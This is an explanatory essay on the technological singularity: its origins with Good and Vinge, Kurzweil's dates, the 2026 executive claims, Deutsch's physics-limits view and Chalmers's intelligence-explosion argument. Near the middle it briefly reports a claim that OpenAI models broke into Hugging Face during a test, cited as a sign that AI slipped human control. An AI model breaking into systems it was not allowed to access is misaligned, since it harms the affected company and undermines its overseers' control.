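# The technological singularity as a prediction, and why it is compared with religious expectation

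## What a technological singularity is said to be

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes technological change too fast or too strange for people to foresee. Most of those who predict it expect the intelligence to be artificial, though some expect people to achieve it by enhancing their own brains or joining them to machines. Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer and mathematician at San Diego State University, gave the word most of its present sense in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). For decades afterwards, the singularity was mainly a subject for futurists and novelists. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies began to say that it had started or was close, but they used the word in different senses, as had the people they took it from.

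### The word and its first uses

According to The New Republic's *The Prophet*, mathematicians call a point a singularity when a model breaks down there, and astrophysicists use the word for the infinitely dense centre of a black hole. For example, the function 1/x grows without bound as x shrinks towards zero, and has no value at zero. Near an "essential singularity", a function of complex numbers approaches no limit, not even an infinite one.

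John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and modern computing, seems to have been the first to apply the idea of a singularity to history. The evidence is one sentence in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memorial article by his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology and people's way of life were changing faster and faster. The trend seemed to lead towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam was paraphrasing, and he did not date the conversation or mention a mechanism or thinking machines. The sentence just before it concerns von Neumann's fear that people might one day lose their curiosity about science, so he may have had in mind a change in values as much as in machinery.

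The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design machines better than itself. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century. In the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he wrote that human survival depended on building one early. He expected the first to run on vast artificial neural circuitry, but he declined to speculate about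 the machines that would come after it: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

Three terms in current use come from this argument. Recursive self-improvement is AI building better AI, which is in turn better at building AI. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement in which each round comes faster than the last. Superintelligence, the modern word for what Good's machine would have, is an intelligence that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field. Good gave a reason to expect recursive self-improvement, but not to expect the rounds to get shorter. They might get longer if each improvement is harder to find than the one before. Later, more formal versions of the argument try to fill this gap.

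### Vinge's essay and Kurzweil's dates

In his 1993 essay for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, Vinge quoted both von Neumann and Good, and combined von Neumann's word "singularity" with Good's mechanism. He saw four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arise: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Whichever came first, progress would speed up, because the new intelligence would do the inventing and could invent a still greater intelligence.

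Vinge explained the size of the change by an analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests a design through the survival or death of actual organisms. People can run "what if" experiments in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection can. Vinge thought that minds able to run such experiments much faster still would differ from people roughly as much as people differ from other animals. He called the event a singularity because it is a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

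Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. He remarked that von Neumann still appeared to be thinking of normal progress, which alone would bring only a glut of technical riches. He also distinguished two grades of superhuman mind. A "weakly superhuman" mind is a human-equivalent mind running very fast, while a "strongly superhuman" one is better in kind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, at any speed, would add up to one human insight. Much of what people later wrote about unknowable futures depends on the strong grade, because a fast human-equivalent mind might outpace us, but we could still follow its reasoning given enough time.

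Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, basing these dates mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He was less certain that it would come at all than his reputation suggests. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, he wrote, the hardware of 1992 might fall short of the brain by ten orders of magnitude. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the design work needed to continue it, and the singularity would never happen. People would probably look back on the period as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. If a singularity was possible, however, he held that nobody could prevent it, because every advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage that a country that banned it would only ensure that another country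 got it first.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a general readership with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), subtitled "when humans transcend biology". He held that technology grows exponentially, and extrapolated that the twenty-first century would bring some twenty thousand years of progress at the rate of the early 2000s, about a thousand times as much as the twentieth century (quoted in MIT Libraries, 2011). He expected that by 2029 scientists would have reverse-engineered the human brain and computers would have reached human level in hardware and software, and he put the singularity in 2045. He kept both dates in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, as the Romanian news agency Mediafax reported in *„Profetul” singularității*.

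It is less clear what is supposed to happen in 2045. According to the publisher's summary of Kurzweil's sequel, people will by then be connecting their brains directly to AI and multiplying their intelligence a millionfold. In the 2005 book, Kurzweil projects that the hardware produced that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence was when he wrote it. AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, found this choice of year hard to understand in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. A billionfold margin might set an upper limit on when something disruptive should have happened, but it does not explain why the human-level machines Kurzweil expected by the early 2030s would disrupt nothing for more than a decade.

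Exponential growth has no mathematical singularity, because a quantity that doubles at a fixed interval, such as every two years, is finite at every date. To reach a singularity at a definite date, growth must be hyperbolic, which means that each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the next six months, the next three, and so on, an infinite number of doublings fits into two years. No physical quantity can do that, so the formula must fail before the two years are up, which is close to what "singularity" means in mathematics. Good's and Vinge's picture of ever shorter rounds of improvement resembles hyperbolic growth, while Kurzweil's 2045 is the date when an exponential curve reaches a level he chose.

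### Three schools that contradict each other

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who helped found what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted the meanings of "singularity" into three schools of thought. He gave each a modest "core claim" and a bolder "strong claim" (Yudkowsky, 2007).

Kurzweil's school of thought is called accelerating change. Its core observation is that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so people who expect the next few decades to resemble the last few will underestimate how much will change. The strong claim adds that this acceleration follows smooth, typically exponential curves, which forecasters can use to predict when a given technology will arrive.

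Yudkowsky named Vinge's school the event horizon, after the boundary of a black hole, which no signal from inside can cross. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all technology so far, and that a future shaped by better brains will differ in kind from anything people have known. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because a person would have to be at least as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it would do, just as they would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to know where it would move.

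Good belongs to the intelligence explosion school, as does Yudkowsky by his own account. Intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9 more of similar size, the process dies out after ten improvements in total, including the first. If the average is 1.1, the process continues indefinitely, and the fiftieth round alone contains more than a hundred improvements. Yudkowsky expected the average to exceed one, producing a surge to minds orders of magnitude more powerful than ours before any physical limit stopped it.

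The core claims of the three schools support one another, but their strong claims conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099. This contradicts the event horizon school's claim that no one can predict what happens after that arrival. The forecaster also assumes that progress will keep its old pace after machines take over the research, which an intelligence explosion rules out. The event horizon and intelligence explosion schools also conflict with each other, because predicting a surge to superintelligence means predicting what follows the arrival of smarter minds.

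Of the three strong claims, absolute unpredictability looks the weakest. A weak chess player cannot predict Deep Blue's next move but can safely predict that Deep Blue will win. Vinge did not hold to the claim strictly himself, since he considered human extinction as one possible result and sketched a world in which some human-equivalent minds work as components of larger ones. Ulam had used the word "singularity" in print in 1958, in a passage Vinge quoted, so Yudkowsky gave Vinge too much credit when he said Vinge coined it.

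### The declarations of 2026

Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, said in January 2026 that "we have entered the singularity" (Kahn, 2026, *Welcome to the singularity*, Fortune). He posted much the same words on 22 July and did not define "singularity" either time.

Speaking after Google's developer conference on 20 May, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity" and described the AI agents of the day as a dress rehearsal, according to Shivam in *AI singularity explained*. This is a more guarded claim, that the singularity is near but has not arrived. In a July essay, Business Standard reported, he estimated the coming impact as "10x of the Industrial Revolution at 10x the speed" and anticipated a time when resources no longer limit progress. He presents the singularity mainly as a transformation of the economy and science.

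Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the podcast *Relentless*, in an episode released on 25 July, that "we're now, like, in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes him and adds the reporter's explanation that the threshold in question is AI able to improve itself. Altman himself described it as a moment that he and others used to discuss over lunch without much seriousness. He had been more exact in his June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*. Shivam notes that Altman wrote there of a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and said that this was not the same as an AI system rewriting its own code with complete autonomy, a qualification he did not repeat on the podcast.

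In August the founders of the payments company Stripe, Patrick and John Collison, wrote to their investors that "as of January 1st, the world had entered the singularity". They conceded that the term was fuzzy and perhaps overworked. As evidence, Stripe told Kahn that new sign-ups had risen by 50 per cent in a year and that the number of companies incorporating through its service for founders had more than doubled. These figures may well reflect a real change in how people start businesses. But new firms could boom while machines remain well below human level, and by Vinge's standard the boom would be at most a symptom of the singularity.

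The fullest statement came from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in a lecture to the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, defined the singularity as a future in which AI speeds up science and technology so much that people find it hard to keep up. He said that 2026 had brought convincing evidence that it was beginning, quoted Vinge on what the word means, and later cited work by AI systems in mathematics, biology and laboratory robotics. Clark's definition requires only the faster pace, not the greater-than-human intelligence that drives progress in Vinge's sentence. Part of his case is a forecast that science as a whole will speed up in the coming years.

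### The objection that nobody has defined it

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies' claims, replied to Musk and Altman in July in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He complained that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined the term and only he had asked them to. He then tried several definitions and concluded that the present met none of them. One was technology beyond human control, but people can still switch AI off. Another was Kurzweil's merger of humans with machines, which has plainly not happened. A third was that nobody can see into the future any longer, and he did not think things had gone that far.

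Some of these tests are better than others. The off switch shows that people could stop AI, but if they choose to leave it running, the change it brings might still be too fast to foresee. On foresight, Marcus offered more opinion than argument. His argument from Good's definition was the strongest. He had earlier drawn up ten tasks for a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, all of which a machine as good as the best humans ought to manage, and by his own count the AI of July 2026 could do two at most. Good required a machine to surpass everyone at every intellectual activity, so one clear failure would be enough to show that AI had not met his definition, whatever the exact count.

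The complaint applies only partly to Clark's lecture three months later, because Clark said what he meant. But he did not specify the pace at which keeping up becomes too hard, so it is difficult to say what observation would show that he was wrong. Marcus allowed that superintelligence may come someday, most likely not in this decade, and called Hassabis's "foothills" the safer word.

Several researchers who spoke to Business Insider after Altman's podcast discussed recursive self-improvement, which is easier to check than a feeling of speed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said he did not believe the threshold had been met and doubted that Altman believed it had. According to Shivam, Russell pointed out that only a month earlier Altman had named March 2028 as the time by which AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research.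 A company that expects to reach that stage in 2028 can hardly have passed it in 2026. The philosopher Nick Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of self-improvement, because current systems do not yet keep learning once they are in use. He added that people might cross into a singularity without noticing, as an astronaut might fall into a black hole. The author James Barrat was the only one who sided with Altman, but for a different reason. Altman had been celebrating progress, while Barrat argued that AI had slipped from human control, citing a test in which OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

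### Reach, speed and the religious comparison

Much of this confusion arises because people use "singularity" for several different claims. One is that humans and machines with the right knowledge can achieve everything the laws of physics allow. This claim includes no date, so a person could hold it and still expect the work to take ten thousand years. Another is that AI capabilities will rise very rapidly, within years or less, once AI does AI research. This leaves open how far they will rise, and a rapid rise that stopped a little above the best human minds would still count as an intelligence explosion. Kurzweil combines the two claims in his forecasts, predicting that rapid progress will lead to a transformed body and mind and naming the year.

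The religious comparison is the argument that belief in the singularity shares the form, motives or history of religious expectation. It concerns the believers and the origin of their belief, so its accuracy does not determine whether superintelligence will arrive, in 2029 or at all.

Yudkowsky's position in 2007 shows that someone can accept one of these claims without the others. He accepted a strong form of the claim of speed, including the chain reaction. He rejected the religious comparison with some irritation, calling it the "dreaded fourth meaning" of the word, held by someone who reads a blog post about a newspaper article, picks up none of the three theses, and decides that it is all "geek religion". His argument does not depend on the claim of reach. It requires that minds can become much more powerful than ours before they meet physical limits, and a reader can accept that while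 denying that such minds would ever achieve everything physics permits.

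## The view that only the laws of physics limit what humans and machines can achieve

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who founded the theory of quantum computing, has given the most careful defence of this view. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argued that people can bring about anything the laws of physics allow, once they know how. He wrote mainly about humans, but he counts any machine that can think as a person, so his argument covers both. He nevertheless rejects the singularity.

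### The argument that no other barrier exists

Some physical changes, such as the construction of a radio telescope, happen only where the necessary knowledge is present, for instance in genes or brains, as Deutsch remarks in a passage that *Travelling at the speed of light* reproduces. He then asks what such knowledge could achieve. His answer, which *Book Review*, a long online summary of the book, quotes in full, is that there are only two kinds of conceivable transformation: those that a law of nature rules out, and those that are "achievable, given the right knowledge". He argues for this by supposing the opposite:

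1. Suppose that no law of nature forbids a certain transformation, yet technology could never bring it about, whatever anyone knew.
2. This permanent failure would be a regularity in nature, and people could test it.
3. Every regularity in nature has an explanation.
4. The explanation of this regularity would be a law of nature or a consequence of one.
5. A law of nature would therefore forbid the transformation after all, which contradicts the supposition.

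For centuries inventors tried and failed to build a perpetual motion machine, which would do work forever without fuel. Physicists eventually explained the failures by the laws of thermodynamics, so the barrier was a law of nature rather than a lack of ingenuity.

Deutsch applies his dichotomy to a transformation "in a given time with given resources", and changing the time or resources can change whether the laws of physics forbid it. For example, the nearest star beyond the Sun is a little over four light years away, so the laws of physics forbid sending a probe there within four years, but not within a century.

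*David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, a sympathetic but questioning essay, raises the common worry that the conclusion is empty because it says only that if we know how to solve a problem, then we know how to solve it. The essay answers that Deutsch's real point is that there is no other kind of barrier. That point has content because it rules out, for example, the idea that Earth is the only place that could support us. Deutsch asks readers to imagine a region of deep space containing only hydrogen atoms. With the right knowledge, people could turn the hydrogen into other materials and build a home there.

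The premise most open to doubt is that every regularity has an explanation. This is a philosophical principle, not a finding of physics, and some regularities might be brute facts. Deutsch replies that calling something inexplicable is no better than attributing it to Zeus. He adds that an inexplicable part of nature would affect the parts we think we understand, so if anything lay beyond explanation, everything would. These arguments give scientists a good reason to keep looking for explanations, but they do not prove that one always exists. Deutsch is also quick to dismiss philosophers who disagree with him. A review in Physics Today, *The Beginning of Infinity*, called the book's treatment of twentieth-century philosophy "close to caricature".

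Deutsch has proposed constructor theory, which would express the laws of physics as statements about which tasks are possible and which are impossible. His collaborator Chiara Marletto explains in *Formulating Science in Terms of Possible and Impossible Tasks* that physicists usually work instead from initial conditions and laws of motion, which they use to predict, for example, where a comet will go. If constructor theory succeeds, physicists will be able to say more exactly which tasks are possible, but they may still not know how to do them.

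### People as universal explainers

Even if the dichotomy is correct, the right knowledge might be beyond us. Deutsch denies this because he thinks people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. A good explanation, in his sense, accounts for what we observe and is hard to vary. The tilt of the Earth's axis is a good explanation of the seasons because each detail helps account for them, and changing any detail would spoil the explanation.

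Deutsch compares the human mind to a number system. Tally marks and Roman numerals become unwieldy as numbers grow, but the ten Hindu-Arabic digits can express any whole number, so no better system could express one that they cannot. He thinks that human thought made a similar jump to universality when our ancestors began to create explanations.

Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, argues from computer science that "human brains can think anything that AGIs can". An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that thinks as people do. His premises are that all thinking is a form of computation and that any computer with a universal set of elementary operations can emulate the computations of any other. Brains and AGIs would differ only in speed and memory, and technology could make those equal.

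If this is right, a machine might think faster than us and remember more, but it could not have an idea we were incapable of understanding. In Vinge's terms, machines could be weakly but not strongly superhuman. Deutsch concludes in his book that in every important sense humans and AIs "will never be other than equal". This is his main reason for rejecting the singularity. If people can always catch up by improving their own speed and memory, there is no point after which the future is shaped by minds they cannot understand.

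The argument's step from emulating a computation to understanding it is too quick. A clerk with enough time and paper could carry out by hand every step of a program that proves a theorem and still not understand why the theorem is true. Deutsch says that people create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses. He therefore means more by thinking than following steps, so the universality of computers is not enough to show that people are universal explainers.

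Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, takes the opposite view. He told a physics conference in Denver in March that people may be incapable of understanding a theory of everything, just as cats will never understand chess (Chua, 2026, *Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?*). The economics writer Noah Smith argues in *A conversation with Claude* that human science relies on laws short enough to write in a few lines. He adds that nature may also contain useful patterns too complex for a person to hold in mind, perhaps in biology or materials science, and he expects AI to find them.

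In reply to the comparison with cats, Deutsch reads the evidence as showing that animals do not create explanations. Apes, for example, can copy the use of a tool without understanding why it works. If so, people differ from cats because they can create explanations, and this gives no reason to expect a further gap above us. The reply works less well against Smith, whose argument needs only a pattern with too many parts for us to grasp, not a new kind of mind. Deutsch would presumably call that a limit of memory, which technology can remove.

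The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel challenged him on this point on the Dwarkesh Podcast, doubting that anyone could expand the speed and memory of human brains so easily. Patel also asked whether everyone is a universal explainer. In a national literacy survey, 21 to 24 per cent of Americans fell into the lowest level, where people cannot perform tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip, and Patel asked whether they could have invented quantum computing.

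In his 2019 essay, Deutsch suggests that people's failures are a poor guide to what their brains could do. For hundreds of thousands of years, he writes, our ancestors were capable of creative thought but made almost no progress, because their cultures trained children never to deviate from tradition. Upbringing may explain some failures of understanding, but this explanation is hard to test, because he could apply it to almost any failure.

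These objections weaken Deutsch's view of people more than they weaken the claim that only physics limits what can be achieved. If machines can understand things that people cannot, humans and machines together might still achieve everything physics allows, though people would have to take some of it on trust.

### Neither a utopia nor a date

Deutsch has two slogans, that problems are soluble and that problems are inevitable. Each solution brings new problems, which are better ones to have. When Horgan asked him to describe his utopia in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, he said he opposed utopianism because progress comes only through piecemeal and tentative improvements. He also does not expect physicists to find a final theory, since he guesses that each deeper theory will reveal deeper problems.

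Deutsch is just as suspicious of dates. According to *Book Review*, he calls a forecast a prophecy if it ignores the growth of knowledge. A notorious example is Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968), which predicted mass famine within a decade. New knowledge is unpredictable because anyone who knew today which law of physics scientists would discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. Kurzweil's dates of 2029 and 2045 depend on discoveries that nobody had made when he chose them, so Deutsch has grounds to call those dates prophecies too. By the same reasoning, Deutsch cannot promise that any particular discovery will come soon.

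A talk summary in Deutsch and Siskin, *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, records Deutsch's view that AGI is inevitable but very hard to create, that there is no sign it is imminent, and that progress in AI is not progress towards it. He argues that engineers improve an AI such as a chess program by restricting it to moves that serve a fixed goal, whereas an AGI would have to be free to choose its own goals and might decide not to play chess.

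Telecom Live's *Would that be enough to convince you* reported that David Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* came up as Sam Altman's favourite book at an event in Berlin in September 2025, where the host surprised Altman by bringing in Deutsch by video. The two men reportedly agreed that an AI might count as having human-level intelligence if it solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling general relativity with quantum theory, and could explain how it had done so. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* complicates this account, reporting that Deutsch thinks nobody can test for general intelligence as they would test software, because human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations".

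### Technological maturity and the merger with machines

Deutsch argues that people can achieve whatever physics permits. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom conjectures that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. He calls this the technological completion conjecture. A civilisation that had obtained all these capabilities would have reached what he calls technological maturity, with economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible level.

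Bostrom calls this a conjecture because it could be false. Some technology might be consistent with physics but so difficult that people would never develop it, even with unlimited time. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even if they kept working on other things. The conjecture also applies only if development continues, and extinction, a lasting collapse of civilisation or a permanent decision to stop would end it. Because the conjecture includes no deadline, a thousand years of failure at some task would not refute it, and it gives almost no guidance about this century.

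Maturity is mostly compatible with Deutsch's rejection of a final state, because a civilisation could control matter almost as well as physics permits and still have theorems to prove and disputes to settle. But if any theory may be wrong, as Deutsch believes, nobody could be sure of having reached maturity, because they would be judging the maximum by laws they might later have to revise.

Kurzweil more specifically expects these achievements to come from humans merged with their technology. He divides the history of the universe into six epochs. In the fifth, human technology merges with human intelligence, and in the sixth the universe "wakes up" as intelligence spreads through it. In a passage quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he predicts that by 2045 people will have merged with the AI they built, making their effective intelligence a billion times greater. The publisher's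 summary of his 2024 sequel gives the increase as a million times.

Deutsch also expects add-ons for the brain, so he need not object to a merger with machines, though he would object to treating it as a new stage of mind. Kurzweil measures intelligence largely in calculations per second, while Deutsch thinks extra speed and memory let people do more of what they can already do. In Deutsch's account of prehistory, capable brains produced almost nothing new for hundreds of thousands of years, which suggests that computing capacity alone does not lead to new ideas.

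Kurzweil accepts that the known universe can support only a finite amount of computation. But he suggests that a future civilisation might create or colonise other universes, which would let its intelligence grow past any finite level and make the word "singularity" mathematically apt. He admits that this is speculative. No established theory provides a way to do it, and his main argument is that such a vast intelligence would probably find a way if one exists. This argument is close to Bostrom's conjecture without its condition, applied to a capability that may be impossible.

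In 2026, prominent advocates of combining humans and AI in research made narrower claims. In a lecture in Oxford, published as *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) said that by building AI people "can expand the frontiers of science and technology by equipping ourselves with a tool" for thinking about the greatest challenges the species faces. He forecast that in April 2027 a team of humans and an AI system would make a discovery that later wins a Nobel Prize. Schwartz told his audience in Denver, Chua reported, that "if we use AI augmentation, we can get 10,000 Einsteins a century" instead of the one we get now. Another speaker, Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking in a personal capacity, disagreed with Schwartz, arguing that asking good questions is the essence of physics and remains a human skill so far. Neither Clark nor Schwartz claimed in these talks that the laws of physics are the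 only limit. Both predicted faster discovery, which could still stop well short of everything physics allows.

### From permitted to discoverable

No law of nature prevents anyone from opening a safe with a twenty-digit combination, and a person who knows the combination can do so in under a minute. A burglar who tries one combination per second would need about three trillion years to try them all. If the lock clicked whenever a single digit was right, the burglar could find the digits one at a time, in at most two hundred tries.

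Both safes are "achievable, given the right knowledge", but with the second, the burglar can tell from the clicks when a guess is partly right. Deutsch recognises the difficulty, and describes the quest for understanding as a search through a space of ideas "far too large to be searched exhaustively". In his view, people succeed anyway because they guess at explanations and criticise the guesses, and criticism serves the same purpose as the clicks. But his argument does not show that every technology permitted by physics can be found with this kind of help, and mathematicians know of many problems for which they have no fast method.

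Deutsch could reply that the dichotomy also applies to finding knowledge, because finding knowledge physically changes a brain or a notebook. He told Horgan that there are "no insuperable impediments to the creation of knowledge other than laws of physics". But then the dichotomy implies only that people can find the combination if they know how to find it, and it leaves open whether they can learn how. Deutsch's optimism about discovery really depends on his belief that people are universal explainers, and even that belief sets no limit on how long they will take.

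Learning how to do something that physics permits can take a very long time. In the third century BC, Aristarchus proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun. The Athenians objected that the stars should then appear to shift over the course of the year. They do, but by so little that nobody measured the shift until 1838, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Michael Nielsen*. Physics permitted the measurement throughout those two thousand years. Deutsch's clause about "a given time" does not cover such a wait, because it refers to the time needed to carry out a transformation, not the time needed to learn how.

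### From discovered to done

Controlled nuclear fusion shows how many steps can lie between what physics permits and a working machine. The Sun runs on fusion, so physics permits it. Doing it on Earth usually means heating two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, to more than a hundred million degrees. In the 1950s the British engineer John Lawson calculated how dense the fuel must be, and how long it must stay hot, for a reactor to produce more energy than it consumes, and his results did not rule out a power plant.

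Fusion researchers knew what conditions they needed before they knew how to produce them. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California became the first laboratory to get more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the target, releasing 3.15 megajoules with 2.05 megajoules of laser light. That was about seventy years after the research began, even though researchers could measure temperature, density and confinement at every stage and see how far they still had to go.

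The experiment was also far from being a working power station. The lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid, about a hundred times the energy the fusion released. A commercial plant of this type would need far better lasers and targets, and would have to fire several times a second for years. It would also have to make its own tritium, which is scarce and has a half-life of about twelve years. As far as anyone knows, physics permits all of this. Better designs, whether from people or AI, would help, but someone would still have to build and test the machines.

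Someone would also have to pay for fusion plants. If solar panels with batteries supplied electricity more cheaply, investors might never build more than a few fusion plants, even if people knew exactly how to build them. Large-scale fusion power would then be like a solid gold sphere a mile wide. No law of nature forbids the sphere, and people could probably learn to make one, but there may never be a time when anybody thinks it worth the cost.

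Deep Dish's *Book Review* says Deutsch believes that nothing in principle prevents an end to death. The tendency of isolated systems towards disorder does not forbid it, because a living body takes in energy and can use it for repairs. But progress is slow, because researchers would have to follow people for decades to show directly that a drug adds twenty years to human life, unless they found an early sign that reliably predicted the result. Even then, governments and patients might disagree about whether to use the drug.

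Deutsch would probably accept most of this. He argues that problems are soluble, but has never claimed that progress is automatic. He might add that unwillingness to pay often comes from a lack of knowledge too. He defines optimism as the view that "all evils are due to a lack of knowledge", and told Horgan that these evils include war. A society that refuses to fund a cure for a terrible disease may not understand what it is giving up, or may not have learned how to make good collective decisions.

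This reply greatly broadens the meaning of "knowledge". If it includes knowing how to persuade a parliament, then almost any failure that physics does not require becomes a case of missing knowledge, and it is hard to imagine an observation that would count against the dichotomy. The reply also fits some cases badly, since a society that declines to build the gold sphere is not missing any knowledge.

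The reply is strongest where a whole culture prevents people from looking for new knowledge. The laws of physics were the same in the Stone Age as they are now and, if Deutsch is right, people then were just as capable of understanding them. Yet development almost stopped for hundreds of thousands of years, and Bostrom's conjecture holds only if that does not happen again.

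## The view that AI improving AI will bring an intelligence explosion

Deutsch and Bostrom give no reason to expect fast progress. The argument for fast progress begins with Good, who inferred in a single sentence that a machine able to design better machines would lead to an intelligence explosion. Later writers supplied the missing steps, first in a philosophical argument with explicit premises and more recently in an economic model. Researchers try to estimate the model's main parameter from data.

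### Chalmers's version of Good's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), calls a machine AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, his label for superintelligence, exceeds that person by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. The argument runs:

1. People will build AI before long.
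2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon.
4. AI++ will therefore exist before too long.

Chalmers attaches the condition "absent defeaters" to every step of his argument. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a loss of interest. He kept the definition narrow because a broader one would reduce the argument to the nearly empty claim that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it. His deadlines are loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon" meaning within decades. In 2010 he said he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within thirty years, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

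He supports the opening premise by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it faster. He bases the step to AI+ on what he calls an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not extendible, and neither is copying a brain into a computer, since a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Today's AI systems are built with machine learning, so this premise seems more plausible now than when he wrote.

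The step from AI+ to AI++ also depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can build a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, then after 49 generations the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then to 2.5, intelligence levels off about 21 per cent above its starting point.

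Chalmers thought that diminishing returns of this kind were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his argument, but he found the proportionality thesis plausible. He wrote that small differences in ability among people seem to produce large differences in what they design, and gave the example that Alan Turing gave the world the computer while an average person designs nothing important. The example shows that talent matters a great deal at one level, but not that the next gain in talent would bring an equally large gain in design, which the thesis requires at every level.

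Some critics doubt that intelligence is a single quantity. Chalmers replies that the argument doesn't require it to be. The argument needs only one ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, where better programmers might write still better programmers, and a link between that ability and others that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. If the link is weak, programming ability could explode while science went on much as before. Chalmers thinks a lack of will is the most likely thing to stop an explosion, either because people decide against building such machines or because the machines don't want to build successors.

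### The speed explosion

Chalmers also describes a speed explosion, an idea he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose that computers double in speed for every two years of work their designers put in. While the designers are human, that means one doubling every two years. Once the designers are programs running on the computers they design, every doubling also makes the designers work twice as fast. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and so on. After n generations the time elapsed, in years, is

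2 + 1 + 1/2 + ... = 4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ)

This sum approaches four but never exceeds it, so infinitely many generations fit into four years. After the tenth generation, about a day and a half remains.

A speed explosion alone would produce designers with human-level intelligence who think faster and faster. Vinge calls such minds weakly superhuman. An intelligence explosion alone, in Chalmers's sense, could produce ever more intelligent machines at a steady pace, say one every ten years. A stricter sense also requires each generation to arrive faster than the last, so it combines the two explosions. If each machine is twice as fast as its predecessor and 10 per cent more intelligent, both quantities pass every finite level within the four years. Chalmers adds that physics forbids this, but he still thinks the argument gives some reason to expect speed and intelligence to approach whatever the physical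 limits are.

The example assumes that a doubling always takes two years of a designer's work. But the work may become harder as designers use up the easy ideas, and twice as many designers may not finish it twice as fast. The growth model now in use has a term for each of these effects.

### The growth model

The economist Charles Jones proposed the model in 1995 to describe technology in general. Applied to AI, it gives the speed at which software improves:

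dA/dt = c · A^(1−β) · R^λ

Here A is the level of AI software, R is the research effort and c is a constant. A doubles when an improvement is worth as much to research as running twice as many copies of an AI system on the same computers. The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is smaller, the gain is less than double because researchers partly duplicate or obstruct one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c · R^λ / A^β. With a fixed number of researchers and β above zero, this rate falls as A rises. Jones argued that technology grew steadily in the past because the number of researchers kept growing.

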